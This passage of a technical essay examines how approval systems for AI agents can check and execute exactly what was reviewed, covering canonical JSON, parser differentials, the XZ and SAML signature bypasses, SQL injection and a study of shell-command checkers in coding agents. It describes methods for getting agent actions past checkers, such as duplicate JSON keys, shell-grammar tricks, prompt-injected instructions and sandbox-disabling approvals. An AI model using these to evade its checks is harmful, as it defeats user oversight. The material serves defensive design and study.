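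Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. Each record it keeps of the resources has an identifier for the series and a number that rises with every new record. An answer in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that Terraform refuses a saved plan unless both values exactly match the latest record. This check compares Terraform's own records, so it can miss a change made directly through the cloud provider's website. HashiCorp therefore recommends that teams who skip the prompt prevent anyone from changing the infrastructure outside Terraform.

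Saving everything can expose secrets. Terraform's plan file contains the full configuration, the planned values and the input variables. HashiCorp warns that this includes passwords and other sensitive data in readable form, even where Terraform hides them on the screen. An agent runtime that replaces variables with their values has the same problem. It could instead leave a reference to the password in the action, but then it would need to ensure that nobody could point the reference at a different secret.

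### Defaults and image names in Kubernetes

Review should come after defaults are filled in, as it does in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. To start or change something, a program sends Kubernetes a description of the desired object. Before accepting the request, Kubernetes can send it to other programs, known as *admission webhooks*. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, for version 1.35, the webhooks that can alter the request run first and may fill in defaults. Webhooks that can only accept or refuse the request run after all the alterations.

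The order matters because a later change can leave an earlier one incomplete. For instance, one webhook might set a download rule for every program in the request, and a later webhook might then add a program without one. Kubernetes can call the first webhook again, but it does not guarantee to keep doing so until nothing changes. It therefore recommends checking the final object in the second group. An agent runtime with several plug-ins that complete or alter a tool call should likewise wait for the last of them to finish before it requests a review.

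A webhook may also fail to respond. Kubernetes then rejects the request by default. An operator can choose to ignore the failure, which lets the request go ahead without that webhook's check.

A request can also leave out part of a program's name. Kubernetes starts programs from images, which are packages containing a program and the other software it needs. Kubernetes' *Images* gives the example of `busybox`, which Kubernetes reads as `docker.io/library/busybox:latest`, filling in the server that stores the image, the collection and the version.

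The full name still leaves open which image will run, because `latest` is a *tag*, a label that the publisher can move to a different image. If a reviewer approves `log-cleaner:latest` and the publisher then moves the tag, Kubernetes may run a program that the reviewer never considered. Some machines may run the new image while others keep using the old copy they already downloaded. A digest prevents this because it identifies the image's contents. Some operators install a webhook that automatically replaces tags with digests.

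An image name can contain both a tag and a digest, as in `pause:3.5@sha256:1ff6...`. Kubernetes then uses only the digest, so a reviewer who relied on the readable "3.5" would be relying on a tag that doesn't affect what runs.

A digest can also refer to an *image index*, a list of images for different kinds of processor. The digest fixes the list, but which image runs depends on the machine. If the review has to cover the exact program, the runtime needs to identify the type of machine and use the digest of the matching image.

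### Reviewed source code and the program built from it

An image's digest identifies the program that will run but not the source code it was built from. Reviewers usually read source code, the text that programmers write. A *compiler* and other build tools turn it into the program that runs, so the build is another point at which the reviewed and executed artefacts can differ.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, exploited this. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 after investigating why remote logins on his machine were unusually slow. The release packages for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a build script with malicious instructions that were missing from the project's public code repository. On certain Linux systems, the script extracted hidden code from two files that looked like test data and added it to the compression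 library. On some of these systems, the remote login service loaded that library, and the hidden code would have let the attacker run commands on the machine.

The two test files were in the repository, but they contained compressed data that a reviewer could not read directly. The instructions that made them dangerous were in the release package, so anyone who reviewed only the repository was not reviewing what Linux distributors built and shipped. Release packages often contain extra files generated by build tools, so a difference from the repository would not have raised much suspicion.

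*Reproducible builds* address part of this problem. A build is reproducible if independent people who use the same source code, tools and instructions get the same program, byte for byte. They can then compare digests, and if one differs, somebody may have tampered with that build.

Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because two people who built the library from the same malicious release package could have obtained the same malicious program. Reproducing the build would have helped only if they had first compared the package with the repository, or had built directly from the repository. A shared tool can cause a similar failure. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appeared in no source code, so that everyone who used the compiler would reproduce the backdoor.

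An agent runtime can keep a chain of records that links the reviewed source code to the digest of the finished program, and the executor can run only that program. For a script, the chain is much shorter because the interpreter executes the script's text directly. The runtime can show the reviewer the text of `cleanup.sh` and store its digest, provided it does the same for every other script `cleanup.sh` starts.

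### Programs whose behaviour nobody can determine in advance

The full text of a script still does not tell the reviewer everything that the script will do. No general method can work this out for every program. Suppose that somebody had written a perfect checker, which could read any script and always say correctly whether running it would delete the folder `data`. The following argument shows that such a checker cannot exist:

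1. Take any program *P* that has no access to the folder `data`.
2. Write a script that runs *P* and, once *P* has finished, deletes `data`.
3. The script deletes the folder if *P* eventually finishes, and leaves it alone if *P* runs forever.
4. By examining this script, the perfect checker could therefore determine whether *P* ever finishes, whatever program *P* is.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. A checker for arbitrary scripts must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

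Despite this result, a useful checker can recognise many safe scripts and refuse the rest. Real computers have limited memory and scripts can have a time limit, so the question is answerable in principle but rarely in practice. A trial run on a copy of the files may help, although a script can behave differently on another day or with other data.

The easiest way to avoid the problem is to give the agent less expressive tools. If a deletion tool accepts only a list of full paths, a call to it contains no loops, conditions or variables, so a simple program can determine which files it is meant to delete. Many agents have a shell because it is convenient, but routine work such as deleting logs does not need a general programming language.

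Some values are unavailable simply because they do not exist yet. In an example from HashiCorp's documentation, Terraform plans to generate a random name of two words and a hyphen. The plan lists the name's identifier as "known after apply". Terraform then offers a command "to perform exactly these actions", even though it has not yet generated the name. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* notes that developers do not know a container image's digest until they have published the image. A request to publish an image and then run it therefore cannot include the digest.

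The same thing happens if a user asks an agent to back up the logs and then delete them. The backup service creates an identifier only once the backup exists, so a check that refers to that identifier cannot be fully specified at the start.

### Refusing, reviewing in stages or approving within bounds

A system can refuse any action whose missing details it cannot fill in. This is a good default for a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, since the reviewer cannot read the script beforehand. It would be too strict as a rule for all programs, because a coding agent constantly runs tests whose full behaviour nobody can predict, and refusing them would prevent most of its work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* accepts that a system may block some operations that its policy permits, but counts the lost work as a drawback.

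Reviewing in stages avoids many of these refusals. The agent can download the script, and the runtime can then show its text and request approval to run it. A developer can approve publishing an image, and the runtime can then obtain the digest and request approval to run exactly that image. In the backup example, the user can check the finished backup before approving the deletion.

Each stage requires another decision from the reviewer, and the earlier stages have already taken effect by the time the reviewer sees the later ones. This does little harm if the agent has only made a backup. It is dangerous for the transfer between two accounts, where the user might refuse the deposit after the withdrawal. Staged review is suitable when the user could accept stopping after any stage.

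Kodathala and colleagues allow individual arguments to be approved within bounds, which suits some values that do not exist yet. Terraform's random name is a harmless example because the plan fixes the number of words and the separator, and little depends on which words Terraform chooses. Approving a payment without a fixed recipient would be unacceptable even if the plan fixed everything else.

Bounds can also apply to a program's effects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* discusses contracts for tools that would let a system compare a call's possible effects with the approved policy before allowing the call. This comparison depends on the contract being correct. A sandbox gives stronger protection because it enforces the limit while the program runs. For example, the owner could run `cleanup.sh` in a sandbox that contains only the three September logs and has no network access.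 The script might then damage or delete those logs, but the owner would know, without predicting its behaviour, that it could not delete the `data` folder.

For an action as simple as the log deletion, the complete list is better than any of these three responses. The agent can submit the three paths to a deletion tool, and the user can approve exactly those files. Staged review and bounds are more useful for builds, tests and other work where the missing values depend on running a program.

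## Giving each action one written form

A complete action can still be written in many ways. A tool call that deletes the three September logs could give the tool's name before or after the paths, with or without spaces between the fields. *Canonicalisation* converts all these versions into one agreed text, so a rule has to recognise only that text, and an approval holds however the agent wrote the action.

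### What a canonicalisation function must do

Somebody first has to decide which texts count as the same action. Two texts *x* and *y* that do are *equivalent*, written *x* ~ *y*. A canonicalisation function *c* takes a text and returns a text, with three properties:

1. Equivalent inputs give one output: if *x* ~ *y*, then *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*).
2. The output is equivalent to the input: *c*(*x*) ~ *x*.
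3. Applying the function twice changes nothing: *c*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*).

Property 2 is needed because a function that returned the word "action" for every input would have properties 1 and 3 but would be useless.

Any function with properties 1 and 2 also has property 3, because *c*(*x*) is equivalent to *x* and equivalent texts have the same output. Property 3 is still worth testing for, since real programs often lack it. In web addresses, for instance, the code `%2e` stands for a full stop and `%25` for a percent sign. A function that decodes the text once turns `logs/%252e%252e/data` into `logs/%2e%2e/data`. If the executor decodes the result again, it gets `logs/../data`, which leads out of the log folder.

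Whether each action can have one written form depends on which actions count as the same. Fatmi's design requires that all proposals with the same effects on execution have the same canonical form. A deletion tool that accepts only a list of paths can meet this requirement, but a shell cannot. If a program could give two scripts the same form exactly when their effects were the same, it could also tell whether any script has an effect by comparing its form with that of a script that does nothing. Rice's theorem rules this out. Practical systems therefore use a narrower kind of sameness, such as "the same JSON data" or "the same operation on the same file".

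### Merging errors and splitting errors

A canonicalisation function can go wrong in two ways. A *merging error* gives two different actions the same form, and a *splitting error* gives one action several forms.

Latacora's *How (not) to sign a JSON object* (2019) explains that the first version of request signing in AWS, Amazon's cloud service, joined the names and values of a request's fields without separators, so different requests could produce the same signature. For example, an operation that creates a "widget" might have a `Name` field and a dangerous `Unsafe` setting. A request for a widget named `iddqdUnsafetrue` and a request for a widget named `iddqd` with `Unsafe` set to true would both produce the text `OperationCreateWidgetNameiddqdUnsafetrue`. An attacker who persuaded somebody to sign the harmless request could then use the signature for the dangerous one. Flickr, the photo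 service, made the same mistake.

How much harm an error does depends on what the system uses the canonical form for.

| Use of the canonical form | Merging error | Splitting error |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | **Dangerous:** a harmful action passes as an allowed one | The system refuses an allowed action |
| Deny rule | The system refuses a harmless action | **Dangerous:** a forbidden action escapes in another form |
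| Approval | **Dangerous:** the approval covers an action that nobody reviewed | The user has to approve the same action again |
| Detecting repeats | The system blocks a new action as a repeat | **Dangerous:** the same payment can go out twice |

Designers therefore cannot make canonicalisation safe just by leaning towards splitting, which suits approvals but weakens every deny rule in the same system. It also weakens remembered refusals, which work like deny rules. If the user has refused a deletion and the agent resubmits it in a form the system does not recognise, the system asks again, and the user could approve it by mistake. Splitting is less risky in a system that relies mainly on allow rules and approvals, because an unfamiliar form leads to a refusal or another question.

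### The log deletion in RFC 8785

Most tool calls are written in JSON, a text format for structured data. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a set of rules for writing JSON data in exactly one way. The RFC is informational and is not an official internet standard.

Suppose that the deletion tool accepts a list of paths, a `recursive` setting and a limit on the total size of the files. The agent might write this:

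```
{ "tool": "delete_files",
  "recursive": false,
  "max_bytes": 3.0e7,
  "paths": [ "\/srv\/app\/logs\/2026-09-01.log",
             "\/srv\/app\/logs\/2026-09-11.log",
             "\/srv\/app\/logs\/2026-09-21.log" ] }
```

Here `3.0e7` is scientific notation for thirty million, and `\/` is a permitted but unnecessary way of writing a slash. The scheme converts the call as follows:

- **Whitespace:** it removes the spaces and line breaks between fields but keeps any space inside a quoted string.
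- **Strings:** it writes each character in one fixed way, so `\/` becomes `/`.
- **Numbers:** it writes them as the programming language JavaScript does, so `3.0e7` becomes `30000000`.
- **Field order:** it sorts the fields by name, including the fields of any object inside another.
- **Bytes:** it encodes the text in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

The result is a single line of 165 bytes, broken here to fit the page:

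```
{"max_bytes":30000000,"paths":["/srv/app/logs/2026-09-01.log",
"/srv/app/logs/2026-09-11.log","/srv/app/logs/2026-09-21.log"],
"recursive":false,"tool":"delete_files"}
```

The runtime hashes these bytes with SHA-256 to get the digest. The digest would have been the same if the agent had put the paths first or written the limit as `30000000`.

Listing the three paths in a different order would change the digest, because the scheme sorts fields but not list items. This is a splitting error for this tool, since the order of the deletions doesn't matter. A general scheme has to keep the order because the items might be steps that depend on one another, such as a backup followed by a deletion. A runtime with rules specific to the deletion tool can sort the paths before applying the scheme.

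The scheme also requires a program to stop with an error if the data contains invalid characters or a number such as infinity. It forbids objects with two fields of the same name, which different programs may read differently.

Two programs that follow the output rules can still produce different output if one converts strings too early. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of the string `"055"`. A program that turns it into a number while reading the data will write it back as `"55"`. Converting a time of day in the same way may add three decimal places. Either change produces a new digest, so a program should treat such values as plain text until it has finished canonicalising.

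### Long numbers

JavaScript stores a number as a *double*, a 64-bit format with 53 bits of precision. A double can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, which is 9007199254740992. Just above that, it can represent only even numbers, so JavaScript rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992.

If an agent proposes a payment to account 9007199254740993 and writes the account as a number, the canonical form rounds it to 9007199254740992. This is a merging error, because payments to the two accounts have the same digest. Python keeps long whole numbers exact, so a Python executor that works from the agent's original text pays account 9007199254740993, which does not appear in the approved form.

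Rundgren and colleagues recommend that whole numbers stay between −9007199254740991 and 9007199254740991, and they require programs to use strings for values that do not fit. The limit is one less than 2⁵³ because 9007199254740992 may be the result of rounding 9007199254740993. The runtime has to check the agent's original text because an ordinary JSON reader silently rounds numbers that do not fit, and the original value cannot be recovered afterwards.

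An account number should be a string, as it may begin with a zero and nobody does arithmetic with it. A double cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly, so a tool can instead take an amount of money as a string or as a whole number of cents.

### File paths and look-alike letters

RFC 8785 treats a file path like any other string. The paths `/srv/app/data` and `/srv/app/logs/../data` therefore have different canonical forms, and a deny rule that lists only the first would miss the second.

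Deleting each `..` together with the folder name before it works unless that folder is a link. If `/srv/app/logs` is a link to `/mnt/disk2/logs`, Unix follows the link before it moves up a level, so `/srv/app/logs/../data` leads to `/mnt/disk2/data`. Deleting `logs/..` from the text would give `/srv/app/data`, a different folder. A runtime can avoid this error by having the operating system resolve the path.

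Whether two paths name the same folder also depends on the operating system. Linux normally treats `Logs` and `logs` as two folders, while Windows and macOS normally treat them as one. A function that converts every path to lower case would therefore give different folders on Linux the same written form, while one that leaves the case alone would allow several written forms for the same folder on a Mac.

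Accented letters raise a similar problem. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, allows "é" to be written as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. CBOR Book's *Determinism* explains that the two versions look identical but have different bytes. Latacora adds that the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega also look the same but have different numbers.

Unicode defines *normal forms* that provide a single version in such cases. Rundgren and colleagues leave this step out of their scheme and require every program to keep strings as they are. This is right for file names on most Linux systems, where a folder can contain two files that both appear as `café.log`. Normalising the names could make the executor delete the wrong one. On a Mac, both spellings normally refer to the same file, so a deny rule for that file has to cover both.

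No Unicode normal form merges the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а", because they are different letters. A folder named `data` with a Cyrillic letter is a different folder from one spelled entirely in Latin letters, and a canonical form should keep the two separate. Someone reading the path on a screen may still not be able to tell them apart. If the owner's file names use only Latin letters, the runtime can refuse any path that contains letters from another script.

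### Canonical actions in three agent systems

RFC 8785 can show that two texts contain the same data, but not that `rm`, `delete_files` and a storage service's `remove_object` all delete something. Three designs published in 2026 address this by describing the operation itself.

Faramesh, Fatmi's design from January, uses seven fields. For the log deletion they might contain:

```
actor:         the owner's maintenance agent
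target:        file system of the web server
operation:     delete
resource:      the three September log files
parameters:    recursive = false
blast radius:  three files
context:       production
```

"Blast radius" classifies how much the action could affect. A converter replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in order. The rules are applied only to the result. Fatmi counts this converter among the components everybody has to trust, which is appropriate because a mistake in it affects every rule.

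He illustrates it with three requests to put a payment service into production: an English sentence, one that uses the word "deploy", and one that uses "release". All three become the same canonical action. In some companies, however, deploying a program means installing it, while releasing it means making it available to customers. Treating the words as synonyms there would be a merging error, so each organisation has to check the vocabulary against its own tools.

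Fatmi also argues, too strongly, that decisions based on an agent's raw proposals cannot be deterministic. A rule that reads the raw text always gives the same answer to the same text, and it can give the same answer to different versions of the same action if it recognises them as equivalent. The practical advantage of a canonical form is that one converter handles these differences for all the rules.

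In one of Fatmi's tests, 10,000 conversions produced a single digest. This is some evidence against splitting errors, but a converter that gave every action the same digest would have produced the same result. A test for merging errors would need pairs of similar actions that differ in an important way, such as payments to neighbouring account numbers.

*AIRGuard*, from May, uses four fields. It takes the kind of operation from a fixed list, so that equivalent tools from different toolkits fall under the same rule. The user's permissions use the same terms, so a program can compare them directly with a proposed action. For example, a permission might allow deletions in `/srv/app/logs` until the current task ends. If the user's permissions do not cover an action, the system applies a stricter default.

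*AIRGuard* includes a field for what led the agent to propose the action, so it distinguishes the log deletion suggested by a web page from the same deletion requested by the user. Fatmi's converter discards the agent's reasons, so it would treat the two as one action. The source helps in deciding whether to trust a proposal, but it is a poor basis for a digest because it is partly a guess about what influenced the model. A different guess would change the digest even though the action would delete the same files.

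With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, *AIRGuard* reduced the share of successful attacks from 36.3% to 5.5% on AgentTrap, a collection of test cases that includes 91 attacks. The system also checks permissions, rates sources and predicts risks, so the result does not show how much the canonical form contributed.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, published the third design, SpecHarness, in September. It checks whether agents follow written instructions. A converter maps each proposal to a canonical action and labels the match "exact", "normalized" or "unmatched". The treatment of an unmatched proposal depends on where it came from:

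- If the system was supposed to check this kind of action, it reports an error.
- If the proposal belongs to an isolated channel that the designers declared in advance, the action may run, and the system checks its results afterwards.
- If the designers explicitly left the action out of scope, the system's basic policy applies.
- If the system does not support the action at all, it refuses it.

The label prevents the converter from forcing an unfamiliar action into the nearest known form. Checking the results afterwards is reasonable for a file in an isolated workspace, but too late for a real payment.

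Li and colleagues also address a kind of splitting that a converter alone cannot prevent. An agent that may not use `delete_files` might delete the same logs with a Python script or a backup program's cleanup function. They call an action *closed* if the system blocks each available route to an equivalent effect or sends it through the same check. Their promise that nothing bypasses the check covers only actions that pass an audit for closure. An agent with an unrestricted shell has too many routes for anyone to list, so the audit is realistic only if the system limits the shell or the files it can reach.

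### The trailing space in Faramesh's trace

Faramesh's published trace, in which three email requests share one digest, shows what can happen when a converter goes beyond the rules for JSON. Under RFC 8785, the three requests would have two canonical forms:

```
{"body":"ok","subj":"hi","to":"a@x.com","tool":"email.send"}

{"body":"ok ","meta":{"x":null},"subj":"hi","to":"a@x.com",
"tool":"email.send"}
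```

Under RFC 8785, the requests that differ only in field order would share the shorter form. The request with a space after "ok" and an empty `meta` value would have the longer form, because RFC 8785 keeps the space and the empty value. Faramesh's converter removed both. Its output also orders the fields differently from RFC 8785 and does not use the seven fields of Fatmi's own schema.

The trace contains no rule for removing the space. A converter that trimmed every string this way would make some different passwords identical, as well as some different file names.

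Removing a field whose value is `null`, JSON's term for "no value", can also hide a difference between two actions. Many web services leave a setting unchanged if a request omits it, but erase it if the request sets it to `null`. A request to keep an account's expiry date and a request to erase it could then share one digest. GOBL, a format for business documents, nevertheless uses this rule in its own canonical JSON, removing such fields from objects but keeping empty values in lists.

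These choices are safe only for tools that ignore the difference. A converter should therefore apply a rule such as "ignore a space at the end" only to a specific field of a specific tool, and only after somebody has confirmed that the tool ignores that space too. It should leave everything else as the agent wrote it.

Systems that follow different rules can also compute different digests for the same call. For example, if a checkpoint removes empty fields and the executor follows RFC 8785, the executor may refuse an approved action. In *Canonical Payload Binding*, a draft proposal for a shared standard, Mih and Sokolov (2026) complain that existing specifications restate the same steps with small variations that stop systems from working together. Storing the name and version of the rules beside each digest would at least make the cause of such a refusal obvious.

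### The case for signing exact bytes

Some security engineers prefer to avoid canonicalisation. Latacora calls it a quagmire and a magnet for vulnerabilities, and takes its main example from SAML, a standard that lets one website confirm to another who has logged in. SAML messages use XML, a text format, and the sender signs a canonical version of the message.

The usual canonical form of XML leaves out comments, which are notes that a program should ignore. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

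1. The attacker registers the address `ana@example.com.attacker.net` and logs in normally.
2. The login service signs a message that confirms this address.
3. The attacker inserts an empty comment, so the message contains `ana@example.com<!---->.attacker.net`.
4. The receiving website canonicalises the message, which removes the comment, and finds that the signature is valid.
5. The website then reads the address from the original message. Its XML reader splits the text at the comment, and the website uses only the part before it.

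The attacker is now logged in as `ana@example.com`. According to Latacora, nearly every SAML implementation had this flaw. The canonicalisation followed its specification in treating the comment as irrelevant, but the comment mattered to the program that used the address. For security, two texts are equivalent only if the program that acts on them treats them as the same.

The *Dead Simple Signing Envelope*, or DSSE, avoids this problem by signing the exact bytes of a message together with a label for the message's type. The signed text also includes the length of each part, which prevents the kind of confusion that affected AWS. The receiver checks the signature first and then reads only the bytes it checked. The type label stops an attacker from presenting a signed message of one kind as another. Krishna's *in-toto*, a plan for updating a tool that records how software was built, gives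 security as the reason for switching to DSSE from a format that needed canonicalisation.

If a signature covers a request's exact bytes, two spellings of the same request need two signatures. Latacora considers this unimportant for most requests between programs, and notes that the current version of AWS's signing method covers the raw bytes of the request's body. A bigger problem is that another program may read the message and write it out again on the way, which probably changes the bytes even if the data stays the same. If the bytes change, the signature fails.

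Rundgren and colleagues respond that JSON is much simpler than XML. It has no default values and no *namespaces*, which XML uses to keep names from different sources apart. A signed JSON message also remains readable to every program on its path. The contrast with XML matches the experience of one participant in the mailing-list discussion *Plain text JSON digital signatures*, who recalls giving up on XML canonicalisation and using a fixed template instead.

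The SAML attack succeeded because the website checked one text and used another. Simpler rules lead to fewer mistakes, but they would not have stopped this attack. JSON allows the same mistake, as the payment to account 9007199254740993 shows. The login company SSOReady correctly concludes from XML that the receiver can trust only the canonical version of the message, not the version that arrived.

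### Executing the canonical form

An approval system for agents can take the useful part of each approach. It needs canonical forms because no rule could list every spelling of a forbidden deletion, and it needs exact bytes to fix what the executor will run. A runtime can do both in this order:

1. Read the agent's call once, and refuse it if it contains anything that the canonical form cannot represent exactly.
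2. Fill in whatever the call leaves open, write the canonical form, and stop using the agent's original text.
3. Apply the rules to the canonical form and give the same form to the reviewer.
4. Store its exact bytes and their digest with the approval.
5. Give those bytes to the executor, which checks the digest and runs the action that they describe.

A merging error then does much less damage. If the converter rounds the account number, the reviewer sees 9007199254740992 and the money goes to that account. It is the wrong account, but a reviewer who compares the number with the invoice may notice. If the executor used the agent's original text instead, the comparison would not show where the money was going.

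Fatmi's description leaves this point unclear. His checkpoint forwards an approved canonical action for execution, but he also writes that it does not carry the data the tool receives. If that data reaches the executor by another route, the executor might canonicalise it and compare only the digests. An email ending in "ok " would then pass with an approval for "ok". If the converter rounded long numbers, a payment to the neighbouring account would pass too.

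The canonical form is easy to execute if it closely resembles the tool's own input, as the RFC 8785 version of the log deletion does. A broader description such as "delete, three log files, production" needs another program to turn it back into a tool call, and that program can introduce a new mismatch. It is safer to have the user approve and the executor run the exact tool call, and to derive the broader description from that call for the rules to use.

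Deny rules remain the weak point because a splitting error can still hide a forbidden action from a rule. Running exactly the action that was checked does not help if the rule did not match it. For the log deletion, instead of listing forbidden paths, the owner can allow deletions only inside `/srv/app/logs` and refuse every path that the runtime cannot resolve to a location in that folder.

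## When checker and executor read the same text differently

Storing an action's exact bytes ensures that the executor receives the text the reviewer approved, but the executor may still read that text differently. A *parser* is the part of a program that works out the structure of a text, such as where one command ends and the next begins. A *parser differential* arises when two parsers interpret the same bytes as different instructions. A digest cannot detect this difference because it is computed only from the bytes.

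### A repeated name in a tool call

Suppose that an agent has read a malicious web page and submits this call:

```
{ "tool": "delete_files",
  "path": "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-01.log",
  "path": "/srv/app/data" }
```

The name `path` appears twice. The JSON standard advises against repeated names but does not forbid them, so parsers handle them differently. According to the GitHub discussion *Handling of duplicate keys in JSON*, the UniValue library stores both values but returns only the first. *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the Go programming language's standard parser keeps the last. If the checker used UniValue and the executor used Go, the checker would approve deleting one log file and the executor would delete the `data` folder.

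A check for repeated names can easily miss some. Go's parser also ignores letter case, so `path` and `Path` can fill the same field even though they are different names. The second version of the parser rejects repeated names and distinguishes capital from small letters. In UniValue's case, the program that received the requests already checked for repeated names but missed those inside nested objects.

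Such disagreements are common. The security company Bishop Fox tested 49 JSON parsers and found risky differences in how they handled comments, long numbers and invalid text. The lead researcher wrote, as quoted by PortSwigger, that every programming language in the study had at least one parser with risky behaviour. *Differential testing* gives the same input to several programs and compares the results to find such cases. *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (Kivalo and Ginzboorg, 2026) automates this for 41 parsers in ten languages and two database engines.

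A runtime that refuses repeated names and executes the canonical form leaves no repeated name for a second parser to interpret.

### Android packages and SAML logins

Parser differentials have defeated digital signatures in widely used products. An Android app is a ZIP archive signed by its developer, and Android checks the files against the signature before installing the app. Changing a file normally makes this check fail, as Securelist demonstrates. But an archive could contain two files with the same name. According to Cisco Talos, the part of Android that verified the signature checked the second file, while the part that loaded the app used the first. An attacker could therefore add code to a signed app without invalidating the signature.

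The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, lists Android versions 1.6 to 4.2 as affected. Jeff Forristal of Bluebox Security discovered the flaw. The database entry *APK duplicate file* (2013) dates the fix to February 2013 and Forristal's public report to July.

The second case concerns SAML, the login standard whose signatures attackers had also defeated with comments. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that websites use to check SAML logins. A SAML signature protects the statement "this user has logged in" indirectly. The login service computes a digest of the statement, puts the digest in a small block and signs the block. The website must then check two things:

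1. The signature matches the block.
2. The digest inside that block matches the statement.

The library used two different XML parsers for this. It verified the signature on a block that one parser found, but took the digest from a block that the other found. An attacker could write a message in which the parsers found different blocks, and both checks would succeed even though the signed block had nothing to do with the statement. Anyone with a single valid signature from an organisation's login service could log in as any of its users.

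The first report reached GitHub on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, a researcher found a second differential that made the planned countermeasure useless. Blocking differentials one at a time is risky because nobody knows how many remain. GitHub concluded that the library would have been secure, even with two parsers, if it had taken the digest from the block whose signature it had verified. The maintainers released a repaired version, 1.18.0, in March 2025 and kept both parsers so existing programs would still work. In December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reported that the repair was incomplete in versions up to 1.12.4 but that 1.18.0 was unaffected.

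### Prepared statements

Database programmers have a well-established cure for a similar problem. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and some programs build these commands by inserting a user's text into a template. If the user enters `2026-09` as a month, the result might be:

```
DELETE FROM log_entries WHERE month = '2026-09'
```

But if the user enters `2026-09' OR 'a' = 'a`, the result is:

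```
DELETE FROM log_entries WHERE month = '2026-09' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The second condition is always true, so the database deletes every entry. In this example of *SQL injection*, the program treated the user's text as a month, while the database read part of it as a command.

A *prepared statement* keeps the command and the value separate. The program first sends `DELETE FROM log_entries WHERE month = ?`, and the database works out its structure. The program then sends the value, which the database never parses as SQL. The database therefore treats the malicious text as a month, which matches no entries.

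This protects the structure of the command but does not check the value. A hijacked agent could still supply `2026-08` and delete August's entries. The question mark can stand only for a value, so a program that builds a table name from untrusted text remains exposed.

Similarly, the Unix function `execve` starts a program given its path and a list of separate arguments. If an argument contains a semicolon, which a shell would read as the end of a command, `execve` passes it on as an ordinary character.

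Avoiding the shell fixes which program runs and which arguments it receives, but the protection is weaker than in a database because the program still interprets those arguments. For instance, if a folder contains a file called `-r`, `rm` may read that name as the option to delete folders and everything in them.

### ParseGap's comparison of eight coding agents

Most coding agents still write commands for a shell, so their checkers have to work out what the shell will do. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how Claude Code does this. The checker splits a command at separators such as `&&` and requires every part to be allowed. It ignores certain prefixes that only start another program, so that the rules apply to the program being started. When it cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user.

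Anthropic nevertheless calls rules that restrict a command's arguments "fragile". It also warns that a deny rule blocks the usual way of starting a program but not every way. For limits that must hold however the agent writes the command, it recommends a sandbox.

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, published in November, tested how often such checkers fail. Claude Code was not among the eight coding agents in the study. All eight used their own parser to check a command and then passed the original text to a shell, which parsed it again. For each test command, Li's procedure was as follows:

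1. Give the command to the agent's unmodified checker and record the verdict.
2. Run the same command in Bash, a common Unix shell, inside an isolated container.
3. Record which programs started and which files changed.
4. Count a violation if the checker allowed the command and its effects broke the policy.

The attack totals include only commands that had a forbidden effect in Bash, so a broken attack could not make a checker look better than it was.

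Li traced the violations to 17 root causes. Thirteen of them lay at three boundaries between the checker and the command's effects.

| Where the fault lay | Root causes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 7 | The checker and the shell divided the text into different commands or words |
| The called program | 5 | The checker identified the right program but missed what its options, settings or output files would do |
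| Confinement | 1 | An approval switched off a sandbox that would have blocked the effect |
| Elsewhere | 4 | One rule wrongly overrode another, a classifier missed dangerous commands, and two default modes were too permissive |

One parsing fault came from an open-source library that two of the products shared. It hid a second command from both checkers, so even a rule that explicitly forbade that command had no effect. Individual checkers allowed between 1.5% and 55.8% of 405 attacks built from combinations of Bash's grammar, so careful parsing makes a large difference.

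It helps much less against faults in the second group. Many programs for inspecting files can also write a file or start another program if given the right option. Li tested 55 harmful commands that used only programs on the list of permitted inspection tools. Each of the eight checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of them, and six allowed at least 39. OpenAI's Codex allowed only 3.0% of the grammar attacks but 39 of these 55 commands. One product had special safeguards for 15 individual programs and still allowed 20 of the commands.

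The confinement fault also affected Codex. Its read-only sandbox, tested separately, prevented all 55 commands from changing any files. But when every part of a command matched one of the user's allow rules, Codex ran the command outside the sandbox. A user who allowed a few harmless-looking inspection programs therefore also removed the sandbox that would have contained harmful uses of them. Approving a command should allow it to run but leave the sandbox in place.

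Li also tested the complete products with two language models. Each of the 16 combinations of product and model produced a forbidden effect at least once, 14 of them under rules meant to restrict the agent. The user's prompt directly asked for the harmful command, so these trials show that the faults can be exploited but not how often attackers succeed. In a smaller test of two products, Li placed the instructions in a project's text file. One model carried out all nine attacks and the other carried out three.

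The problem appears to extend beyond the laboratory. Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass the approval of shell commands, 113 of them for a single agent, OpenClaw. Li reported the new faults to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and withheld the inputs that trigger the unrepaired ones.

### ShellPlan

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, applies the idea behind prepared statements to shell commands. It reads the text once, checks the result and runs that same result without a shell.

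In the first step, ShellPlan compiles the text into a *typed plan*, a structure in which every part has a fixed role. A plan is either a single command or several smaller plans joined by connectors such as `;`, `&&` and `|`. A single command has the form

⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, *R*⟩

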